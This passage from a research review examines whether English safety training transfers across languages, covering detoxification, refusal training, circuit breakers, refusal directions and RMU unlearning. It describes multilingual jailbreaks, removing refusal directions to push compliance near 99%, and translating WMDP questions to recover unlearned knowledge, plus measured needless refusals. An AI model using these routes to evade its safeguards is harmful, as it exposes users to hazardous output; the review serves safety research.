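In the Korean example, the correct pairs have similarities of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.75, which average 0.73. Suppose that each of three Hindi sentences has a similarity of 0.90 to its own translation but 0.92 to one of the other English sentences. Hindi would have the higher average similarity, at 0.90, but a retrieval accuracy of 0%, so the two measures would rank the languages in opposite orders.

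The two studies also measured improvement differently. Li and colleagues used the percentage drop in the score, while the later study used the absolute change. If one language falls from 0.60 to 0.36 and another from 0.40 to 0.24, both improve by 40%, but the first falls by 0.24 and the second by only 0.16. A language that starts out less toxic can therefore look as if it benefited less on the later study's measure.

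The instruction-tuned Gemma is a poor test of any predictor because English DPO barely reduced its toxicity, so small differences between languages could be mostly noise. That explanation doesn't apply to Aya Expanse, whose toxicity fell by 40%. Running the original retrieval test on Aya Expanse would show whether the change of measure explains its result.

### Why is Dutch an outlier?

Dutch is one of English's closest relatives, and in mGPT it was among the languages that improved most. In the later study, however, detoxification worked well in German and Swedish but poorly in Dutch. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that models have seen less Dutch, which they call a lower-resource language.

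Figures for other training collections make this unlikely, at least in comparison with Swedish. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a model trained mainly on European languages, lists 46 billion tokens of Dutch and 21 billion of Swedish. *Recipes for Adapting Pre-trained Monolingual and Multilingual Models to Machine Translation* (2020) reports an older collection with 29 gigabytes of Dutch, close to the amount of Italian and well above the amounts of Hindi and Czech. The developers of the tested models may have used a different mix, but there is no general shortage of Dutch text.

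mGPT makes the data explanation look weaker still. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists 61 pretraining languages, and Dutch is not one of them. Neither is Czech or Chinese. The missing Czech fits Li and colleagues' claim that the least-improved languages had the fewest training tokens. But by the same reasoning, Dutch should have been near the bottom, and it was near the top.

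mGPT had evidently seen some Dutch, because one of its 36 toxic neurons promotes "vrouwen", the Dutch word for "women". According to *mGPT* (2022), the training text came from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages, and stray Dutch could easily have slipped in with other languages. Training on English, German and Afrikaans may also have helped the model with Dutch. If so, closely related languages can partly make up for missing data, although this did not help Dutch in the later study.

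### Why can't 17 languages separate the explanations?

The seven languages that improved most in mGPT all use the Latin alphabet, belong to the Indo-European family, share many words with English and have plenty of text online. Any feature that distinguishes these seven from the rest will correlate with detoxification, whether or not it is a cause.

Only the languages that combine these features differently can help to separate the explanations:

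| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web text correlates with detoxification in the Gemma and Llama models | Dutch did well in mGPT without being an official training language |
| Shared script | Hindi, Korean and Arabic did badly in mGPT | Czech did badly too, despite its Latin alphabet |
| Language family | Romance and Germanic languages did best in mGPT | Dutch did poorly in the later study |
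| Aligned representations | Retrieval accuracy correlates with detoxification in four models | Sentence similarity had the opposite effect in Aya Expanse |

Each objection depends on one language or one model, which could be unusual for unrelated reasons. Hindi, for example, may seem to improve less partly because Perspective misses much Hindi abuse. If Perspective gives an insult a low score, removing the insult can't lower the score by much.

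Aligned representations are also compatible with the other explanations. More training data or more shared words could make a model represent two languages similarly, and that similarity could then allow English training to work in both. All four explanations would then be partly right, and a correlation with any one of them would be real, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether collecting more Korean text would help.

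Evidence from beyond the 17 languages doesn't favor a single cause either. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* found that, for rewriting toxic Tatar sentences, training on French worked unexpectedly well and training on Russian less well, even though Tatar and Russian both use Cyrillic. The paper suggests that the model had already learned from a large amount of French instruction data. If so, the training language matters as well as the language in which people use the model.

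Latvian also fits the data explanation poorly. MrBERT's training collection contains less than a seventh as much Latvian text as Czech. Yet in the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, English training removed nearly all of Llama 3.1's harmful responses to Latvian prompts, although some of the harmless responses may have been in English.

To find out what causes transfer, researchers have to change one feature and hold the others steady. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) does this for shared vocabulary by training bilingual models from scratch with different amounts of token overlap. It attributes the mixed results of earlier studies partly to other factors that varied along with overlap, such as how common the shared tokens were. Researchers could run a similar experiment on toxicity by pretraining several models with different amounts of Korean, then giving each one the same English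 DPO.

*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on alignment. It used translated TED talks to train a separate network that maps Aya Expanse's representations of English, French, German and Dutch into a shared space. Reducing bias in that space worked better, and transferred better between languages, than reducing it in the model's own representations. This supports alignment as a cause, although toxicity results from the same model pointed the other way. However, the experiment tested bias rather than toxic text, and all four languages are closely related.

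### What could a developer infer about an untested language?

Suppose a developer has used English DPO on mGPT and wants to know whether it worked in Swahili. mGPT's pretraining included Swahili, but Perspective can't score Swahili text. If the developer had access to the model's internal activations, they could translate 200 prompts and run the retrieval test, which doesn't need a toxicity classifier.

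If Swahili's score were as low as Hindi's, the developer would have good reason to expect a smaller improvement than in Spanish and to check Swahili early. A high score would be encouraging, but the developer would still need to check. The score also wouldn't show how much toxicity remained, because toxicity can fall by a large percentage in one language and still be higher than in others if it started higher.

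All 17 languages in the tests have at least a moderate amount of data, so the existing correlations can't show whether the relationship continues smoothly in low-resource languages or transfer collapses below some level of competence. The poor results for Amharic in *Qwen-Scope* suggest that transfer weakens, but they concern detecting toxic text, not writing it.

The developer also couldn't reuse a prediction for a different model or training method. For Aya Expanse, a prediction based on sentence similarity would have been in the wrong direction. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* found that transfer depended on both the model and the editing method, so the developer couldn't have predicted it from features of Swahili alone.

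These correlations also don't cover side effects such as the model switching to English, so the developer would still need Swahili speakers to compare a sample of its writing from before and after training.

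## Does English harmlessness training make models decline harmful requests in other languages?

English harmlessness training can make a model decline most harmful requests in other languages that it knows well. In the cleanest test, Krasnodębska and colleagues taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse using only English examples. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 67% to 6% on average in 11 other European languages, but in Slovenian it still responded harmfully to one request in five. In languages with much less data, such as Tajik, a released model may hardly refuse.

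### What a refusal requires

Detoxification only has to make abusive words less likely as the model writes. To decline a harmful request, the model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful, and decline instead of answering. English training may teach the last step in a way that works in any language and still fail in Igbo, for example, because the model doesn't recognize that the Igbo request is harmful.

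Suppose a model recognizes 99% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Igbo, and declines every one it recognizes. It will answer 1% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Igbo, even though its tendency to decline the requests it recognizes has transferred perfectly.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a failure. Suppose 100 harmful requests draw 40 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 30 replies that are garbled or off the subject:

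- Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, count harmful answers as a share of all replies, which gives 30%.
- *The Language Barrier* leaves out the irrelevant replies, which gives 30 out of 70, or 43%.
- Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, which gives 60%.

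The three measures differ most in the languages a model writes worst. Comparing languages within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing results across studies.

### The early evidence of weak transfer

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, then gave the requests in all ten languages to the mid-2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 judged the replies after they were machine-translated into English. On a smaller set of replies, its judgments had agreed closely with human judges'.

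| Languages | Unsafe replies, ChatGPT | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, was a particularly bad case, with 28.25% unsafe replies from ChatGPT and 12.7% from GPT-4.

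These figures are for plain requests. Under a deliberate attack, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and 81% on average in the other languages, and GPT-4's rose to 28% and 41%. The relative gap between English and the other languages was smaller under attack because the English rates were no longer low.

*The Language Barrier* used a different set of requests and machine translation, and found a wider gap in GPT-4. Among relevant replies, 0% to 2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. The low-resource figures average 30%, although the paper's abstract gives 35%. Many replies in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. For every 100 harmful requests in Igbo, GPT-4 gave about 28 irrelevant replies, 27 harmful replies and 45 refusals.

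Both of these tests used finished chatbots, so they couldn't show how much of the protection in English had reached the other languages. *The Language Barrier* therefore also trained its own models from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. The researchers translated a collection of English harmlessness examples, giving them versions in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They used these for SFT and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older kind of preference tuning that needs a separate reward model. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta itself had trained for safety.

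| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap opened during safety training. In Meta's version, the rate of harmful responses fell by 42 points in high-resource languages and 23 points in low-resource ones, so a little over half of the effect reached the low-resource languages. That is substantial, but it doesn't measure what English data alone can do, because Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data covered.

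Translating the training data did not close the gap. When the researchers trained on one language at a time, data in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language didn't help in any. One explanation is that the reward model did no better than chance in low-resource languages, so RLHF in Igbo or Hausa in effect rewarded answers at random. The reward model picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with 63.3% in high-resource ones.

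The paper attributes this to a shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, but its direct evidence is limited. After the same SFT, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining did only 2.4 points better in both low- and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not narrow. The harmful rates are also based on few replies, because the base model gave a relevant reply to only 33% of requests in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones.

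### A direct test of English-only refusals

Krasnodębska and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of English training. They applied DPO to altered versions of Llama 3.1 that rarely refused, using refusal pairs either in English alone or in 12 European languages. Their main test had 1,400 harmful requests per language, covering 14 kinds of harm that also appeared in the training data. Two classifiers judged each response, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

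The results for the 70-billion-parameter model are easiest to interpret because it nearly always answered in the language of the request. For eight of the 12 languages, the table gives the share of requests that got a harmful response.

| Language | Meta's released model | Refusals removed | English-only DPO | DPO in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3% | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 0.4% | 49.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
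| Spanish | 1.0% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Polish | 3.3% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 2.4% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 7.4% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Lithuanian | 4.9% | 50.4% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Latvian | 5.6% | 57.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |

English training removed an average of 92% of harmful responses in the 11 other languages, and 73% in Slovenian. Most of the effect therefore transferred, contrary to what the early studies would suggest. But multilingual training lowered the average rate of harmful responses in those languages further, from 5.6% to 0.5%, so Krasnodębska and colleagues have good reason to call English data alone insufficient for this model.

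The 8-billion-parameter model, however, gave harmful responses less often after English-only training (2.5% of responses across the 12 languages) than after multilingual training (3.5%). The paper's text says that multilingual data gave the lowest rates at both model sizes, but its table contradicts this for the smaller model.

The smaller model often switched to English after English-only training, and multilingual training didn't fix this. On average, 69% of its answers were in the user's language after English-only training and 68% after multilingual training. In French, the share was 95% with English data but only 22% with data in all 12 languages.

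An English refusal still protects a Slovenian user from harmful content, but it could hide how the model behaves when it writes Slovenian. English refusals probably don't hide much here. The smaller model responded in Slovenian to 44% of Slovenian requests, and 2.1% of all its responses to those requests were harmful. Even if every harmful response was in Slovenian, only about 5% of its Slovenian responses would be harmful, well below the larger model's 20%. The refusals could still hide more harmful behavior if the model switched to English on exactly those requests that it would otherwise have answered.

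Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. In seven of the 11 other languages, training on English pairs reduced harmful responses more than training on pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, 6.2% of responses were harmful after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. After Latvian training, the model also gave harmful responses to 35% of English requests. This fits the finding in *The Language Barrier* that training has little effect when the data is in a language the model handles poorly.

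The quality of the pairs may have contributed. A researcher reviewed 100 pairs per language and found that the rejected response was dangerous in 93% of the English pairs but only 63% of the Latvian ones, so many Latvian pairs gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

The main weakness of the experiment, as with the toxicity results, is that the English pairs may have restored refusal behavior that Meta had trained into the model, possibly in several languages. Repeating the experiment on a base model that had never learned to refuse would show how much transfer comes from the English training alone.

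### Released models still differ by language

Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the same requests to several unaltered open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 0.6% of requests in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The smaller Qwen2.5 model's rate was 6.7% in English and ranged from 2.8% in German to 23.4% in Slovenian.

English is not always the safest language. Mistral Nemo gave harmful responses to 37.6% of English requests but only 11.4% of German ones. English training that largely failed in English had little protection to transfer, so it can't explain the lower German rate.

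OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the models, with no more than 2% harmful responses in any of the 12 languages. But it almost always replied with the same English refusal, whatever the language of the request. Fewer than 1% of its responses to harmful German requests were in German. The refusal keeps users safe, but some of them can't read it, and it doesn't include an explanation or a safer suggestion in their own language.

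These small models show that large gaps between languages persisted well after GPT-4, but not how large the gap is in today's strongest systems.

### Circuit breakers give more even protection

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found much smaller differences between languages with a method that doesn't rely on teaching refusals. Their training changes a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text, so that it can't continue a harmful answer. A model that starts one typically switches to meaningless text.

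The method trains the model on harmful and ordinary text, comparing its activations with those of a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the original and new activations, or zero if the similarity is negative. If the original activations are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, 3), the loss is 24/25, or 0.96. If the new ones are (−4, 3), they are at right angles to the original and the loss is zero. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the original and new activations, so training keeps them close together.

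Zou and colleagues translated harmful English requests into six languages and measured how often two models complied before and after this training.

| Language | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24.8% → 3.3% | 50.7% → 7.4% |
| Italian | 26.6% → 3.7% | 50.7% → 6.6% |
| Ukrainian | 21.1% → 3.3% | 50.7% → 9.1% |
| Thai | 22.4% → 2.9% | 31.2% → 12.8% |
| Zulu | 4.6% → 2.9% | 6.6% → 3.7% |
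| Guarani | 16.2% → 5.0% | 14.5% → 4.1% |

In Llama 3, the rate fell by 84% to 87% in the first four languages, close to the 90% reduction for plain English requests (from 12.4% to 1.2%). This is strong evidence of transfer if the training data was in English. Zou and colleagues never state the data's language, but it was most likely English, because they describe an uncensored model writing the harmful requests and answers and mention translation only for the test.

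The low-resource rows are harder to interpret. Before the training, both models complied less often in Zulu than in Chinese, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues and *The Language Barrier* had found in GPT-4. Zou and colleagues point out the conflict and leave it to later work. The most likely explanation is that these small models wrote Zulu too badly to give a harmful answer. If so, the drop from 4.6% to 2.9% is weak evidence about the effect of safety training, because the models produced so little harmful Zulu text before it.

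Adversarial training, which means training against known attacks, also had this effect. A version of Mistral trained this way complied with an average of 4.7% of requests in the six languages, compared with 7.3% for the version with circuit breakers and 34.1% for the original. However, adversarial training greatly lowered the model's score on a test of conversation in English, whereas circuit breakers left it almost unchanged.

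This method might transfer better than ordinary refusal training because it acts while the model is producing the harmful answer, not only when it reads the request. A model may fail to recognize that a Ukrainian request is harmful, but once it starts to give dangerous instructions, its activations may still be similar to those it has in English. Zou and colleagues didn't test this across languages, which would require comparing the activations for the same harmful answer in English and Ukrainian.

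### How researchers find a refusal direction

A refusal direction offers a way to look for the shared part of this behaviour inside a model. To find one, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the end of each request, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

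They repeat this at different layers and keep the direction that most affects how likely the model is to start its reply with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry". *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* used 128 requests of each kind per language.

In an invented example with two numbers, the first shows which language the text is in and the second shows how harmful the request seems:

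| Language | Average, harmful | Average, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Thai | (−2, 3.5) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2.5) |
| Yoruba | (−4, 1.3) | (−4, 1) | (0, 0.3) |

All three differences point the same way, so a change along the English direction would affect refusals in every language. But harmful and harmless requests are ten times closer together in Yoruba than in English. If the model refuses only when the second number is above 2, it will refuse a typical harmful request in English or Thai but answer a typical one in Yoruba.

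*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports roughly this for real models. The researchers first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages, seven of which are shown here.

| Language | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
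| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The amount of data available for a language explains only part of this pattern. Japanese is in the same top class as English in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, but Llama 3.1 complied with a quarter of the harmful requests in Japanese.

Removing the English refusal direction from the models' activations sharply increased compliance in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages. Adding a direction made the models refuse more. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, but the models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English.

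So the part of the model that triggers refusals seems to work across languages, and the weak point is recognizing harm. A developer would gain little from adding more examples of Korean refusals, and more from helping the model tell harmful Korean requests from harmless ones.

However, these are finished models whose developers may have used safety data in several languages. A shared refusal direction therefore shows that a model declines in a similar way in German and English, but not that English training caused it to decline in German.

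### Does the direction work in low-resource languages?

Ivanova points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. She tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). She chose them partly because she knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which let her check the machine translations herself.

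The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls English "safety-aligned", Belarusian "partially-aligned" and the other three "strongly misaligned". She counts every reply except a refusal as compliance, so garbled replies probably inflate the highest figures. She also measured successful attacks in Belarusian, where 16% of requests got a harmful answer and 24% counted as compliance.

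Removing a direction can't raise compliance much when it is already 92%. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each direction used up:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

If compliance rises from 92% to 96%, the effect is 4/8, or 0.5, even though the increase is only four points. A negative effect means the model complied less after the removal.

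Removing the English direction had a strong effect in all the languages on this measure, and raised compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99%. Removing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well, except in Bashkir, where the effect was only 0.13. Removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected English, where compliance was 6% afterward. In Bashkir, removing it made the model comply less, with an effect of −1.30.

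Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not work reliably on any language. Her figures show that these directions are unreliable, but not that they always fail. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, an effect of about 0.63. Removing it had no effect on Tajik itself, so it looks more like a noisy copy of the refusal direction than a separate direction.

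The method may be part of the reason. It needs activations from requests that the model tends to refuse, and a model that refuses 8% of harmful Tajik requests provides few such activations. The difference between the two averages may then mostly reflect other differences between the two sets of requests, such as subject or length.

The internal measurements also cast some doubt on the idea of parallel directions, because only the Belarusian direction lined up closely with the English one. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from it. Ivanova also measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separated in each language, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, and the other three between 0.05 and 0.09.

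Adding the English direction gives the best indication of whether English refusals could help speakers of these languages. It cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Even in Bashkir and Tajik, then, the model could decline about half of the requests it would otherwise have answered. But the direction was added to every request in the test, and all of them were harmful. A useful safeguard would also have to let the model answer harmless Tajik requests, which is difficult if the model barely distinguishes them from harmful ones.

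*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) proposes separating two possible causes of failure by comparing literal translations of harmful English requests with versions that express the same intent in terms of the local culture. If the English direction responds to neither, the model represents harm differently in that language. If it responds only to the literal translation, the cultural wording causes the failure. Ivanova's requests were all translated from English, so her results may understate the problem for people who phrase requests in terms of their own culture.

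### Does multilingual safety data fix the problem?

Safety data in several languages usually helps, though few experiments show how much better it is than English data. In an early experiment, Deng and colleagues created 50 English examples, 30% of them harmful requests with safe responses and the rest ordinary questions, and had ChatGPT translate them into nine languages. After fine-tuning on all 500 examples, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%.

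That is a large gain from little data, but the main comparison is with ChatGPT without extra training. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on only the 50 English examples would have shown what the translations added. Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, and found it safer in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4. This supports training for particular languages, although SeaLLM-v2 differed from the other two models in more than its safety data.

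For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language, instead of relying on translated requests, and to label each harm "global" or "local". A question about how to harm oneself is global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education is local, because a reader has to know that the Badjao have been excluded from schooling to see how harmful it is. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

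They used another language model to expand a sample of these prompts, then trained an early version of Aya 23 in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest covered ordinary requests. SFT on the preferred responses reduced harmful outputs by 56.6%. SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7% overall and by at least 37% in every language, and judges preferred the resulting model's answers to ordinary requests over the base model's 71% of the time.

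SFT failed at detoxification but succeeded here, probably because a safe response to a harmful request demonstrates exactly the behaviour the developer wants.

Local examples also helped outside their own culture. Training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. A developer who can afford only a small amount of human-written data may therefore do better to buy local prompts than more versions of harms that English data already covers. But the training used all six languages at once, so these results don't show how well training on English examples alone would have worked.

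Adding a few languages to safety training may not be enough to make a model safe in the rest. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained models on safety data in high-resource languages only and tested them on translated harmful requests. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 1.16% of one set, while Qwen3 with 8 billion did so for 5.88% of that set and 23.39% of the requests from Deng and colleagues. Including text in other languages made the transfer more stable. The same training can be nearly sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, so a developer can't rely on a result from someone else's model.

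### Do the models also refuse harmless requests?

A model can score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. Most of the evidence on needless refusals comes from English, so it is unclear whether a model that has become safer in Thai or Slovenian has simply become more likely to refuse any request in those languages.

Zou and colleagues tested their models on 500 harmless English requests from real conversations. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. The team didn't run the same test in Chinese or Italian, where the risk of refusing harmless requests may be greater. If the ordinary text used to preserve the model's normal behavior was all in English, nothing in the training directly preserved that behavior in other languages.

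The pairs that Krasnodębska and colleagues used carry a similar risk, because every one consists of a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred response, and none rewards the model for answering a harmless question. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed after training, but these tests don't measure whether the model refuses ordinary requests.

The results of their other usefulness test are more worrying. They gave the models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model rate each response from 1 to 5 on how well it did the task. In the six languages they class as low-resource, from Polish to Latvian, the smaller Llama's average fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after multilingual training. The larger model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training and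 to 3.31 after multilingual training. A needless refusal would score badly on this test, but so would a clumsy or irrelevant answer, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

When Deng and colleagues raised the share of harmful requests in ChatGPT's training examples from none to all, the model became safer but less accurate on general questions in several languages. They suspect that the brief refusals they used in training contributed to this trade-off, and suggest using fuller responses that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user.

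The trade-off may not be inevitable. *Who Bridges Safety?* trained only selected internal pathways that different languages share, then tested the model for needless refusals and on ordinary tasks in several languages. Refusal rates on these tests stayed low and close to the original model's. The model also began to refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered in lower-resource languages.

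## Does unlearning in English remove hazardous knowledge in other languages?

Unlearning in English can leave hazardous knowledge usable in other languages, though only a few small studies have tested this. In the clearest case, an unlearned version of Llama 3 answered 3% of hazardous biology questions correctly in English and 37% in Hindi. The original model scored 71% in English, but its Hindi score is missing, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge the unlearning removed in Hindi.

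### What WMDP measures

Most research on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied toxicity. A public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge one step away from building them. For example, the topics include general methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic material, but not how to produce smallpox.

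Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at a conference in 2024 has 3,668 questions. According to *ICCU* (2026), 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Li, Pan and colleagues privately tested two models on 122 biology questions that had been removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. The public score is therefore a reasonable guide to a model's more dangerous knowledge, at least in English.

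Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% if the model always picks one. Li, Pan and colleagues ensured this by counting whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A score of 5% would usually mean that the scoring let the model leave questions unanswered, not that the model had forgotten more thoroughly than one that scored 25%.

### How RMU works

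Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The biology forget set contained research papers from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and the cybersecurity forget set came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the safety gain would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

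RMU first picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keeps it fixed. Training then lowers this loss:

loss = average of |new activation on forget text − c × u|² + α × average of |new activation on retain text − original activation|²

The averages are over tokens, and the bars denote vector length. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless point, whose distance from zero depends on the constant c. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and α sets the weight of this term.

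In an invented example where each activation has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A sentence about viruses has the activation (3, 1), and its squared distance from the target is 9 + 49 = 58. Training might move it to (5, 7), which reduces the squared distance to 2. The later layers then receive an activation that is much larger than usual and carries little information about viruses. A sentence about bridges might move only from (2, 2) to (2.1, 1.9), which adds 0.02 × α to the loss.

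RMU measures this loss at a single layer and changes the weights of only that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Counting only accuracy above chance, RMU removed 84% of the biology knowledge and 83% of the cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which it was supposed to keep.

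When RMU is trained on English text, its loss does not directly scramble the model's activations on Hindi text about viruses or preserve its activations on ordinary Hindi text. Whether RMU works in Hindi depends on how closely the activations for Hindi text about viruses match those for the English equivalent in the layers that RMU changes.

### What happened when researchers translated the questions?

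Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and an older method called LLMU on Zephyr and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. LLMU makes the text to be forgotten less probable while keeping the model's predictions on other text steady. In one set of experiments, the models unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material. In another, they unlearned general biology, using Wikipedia articles, and were tested on the biology parts of MMLU.

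The researchers then asked the same questions in about 40 ways. They translated the questions and answers into 11 languages, rewrote questions as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with everyday words, and put solved questions from unrelated subjects before the test questions. They reported accuracy for the original English questions and for whichever variant worked best.

Unlearning was mostly more robust for WMDP material than for general biology. In the general biology experiments, the best variant roughly tripled accuracy in all four combinations of model and method. In most of the WMDP experiments, it multiplied accuracy by between 1 and 3. The exception was Llama with LLMU, whose accuracy rose about twelvefold on WMDP biology questions in Hindi and nearly eighteenfold on cybersecurity questions in Farsi.

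Those ratios are large partly because the starting scores were so low. In Farsi, for example, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Did the models remember, or just start answering?

Scores can fall this far below 25% because the unlearned models often gave no answer, which Doshi and Stickland counted as wrong. They also report accuracy on only the questions a model answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this second figure gives the approximate share of questions answered. The table covers the five cases in which translation was the most effective variant.

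| Model and method | Questions | Language | Correct, English → translated | Answered, English → translated | Correct when answered, English → translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | WMDP biology | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59% → 49% |
| Llama, LLMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51% → 47% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | WMDP biology | Bengali | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 69% → 33% |
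| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP biology | Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39% → 32% |
| Zephyr, RMU | General biology | Telugu | 9.7% → 29.8% | 25% → 96% | 39% → 31% |

Llama plainly still had some of the knowledge. If it had guessed on the 77% of Hindi questions that it answered, it would have got about 19% of all the questions right, but it got 37.4%. Even the Farsi score of 17.8% is evidence of knowledge, because guessing on 38% of the questions would have given less than 10%. When Llama did answer in Farsi, it was right 47% of the time, about the same as the original model's 46.6% in English. (It may have answered mainly the easier questions.)

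The two RMU results look different. In Hindi, Zephyr's accuracy doubled, but mostly because it answered far more questions. Only 32% of its answers were right, not much better than guessing. RMU may therefore have removed most of the knowledge in Hindi too, or Zephyr may have known little biology in Hindi to begin with. These figures don't show which.

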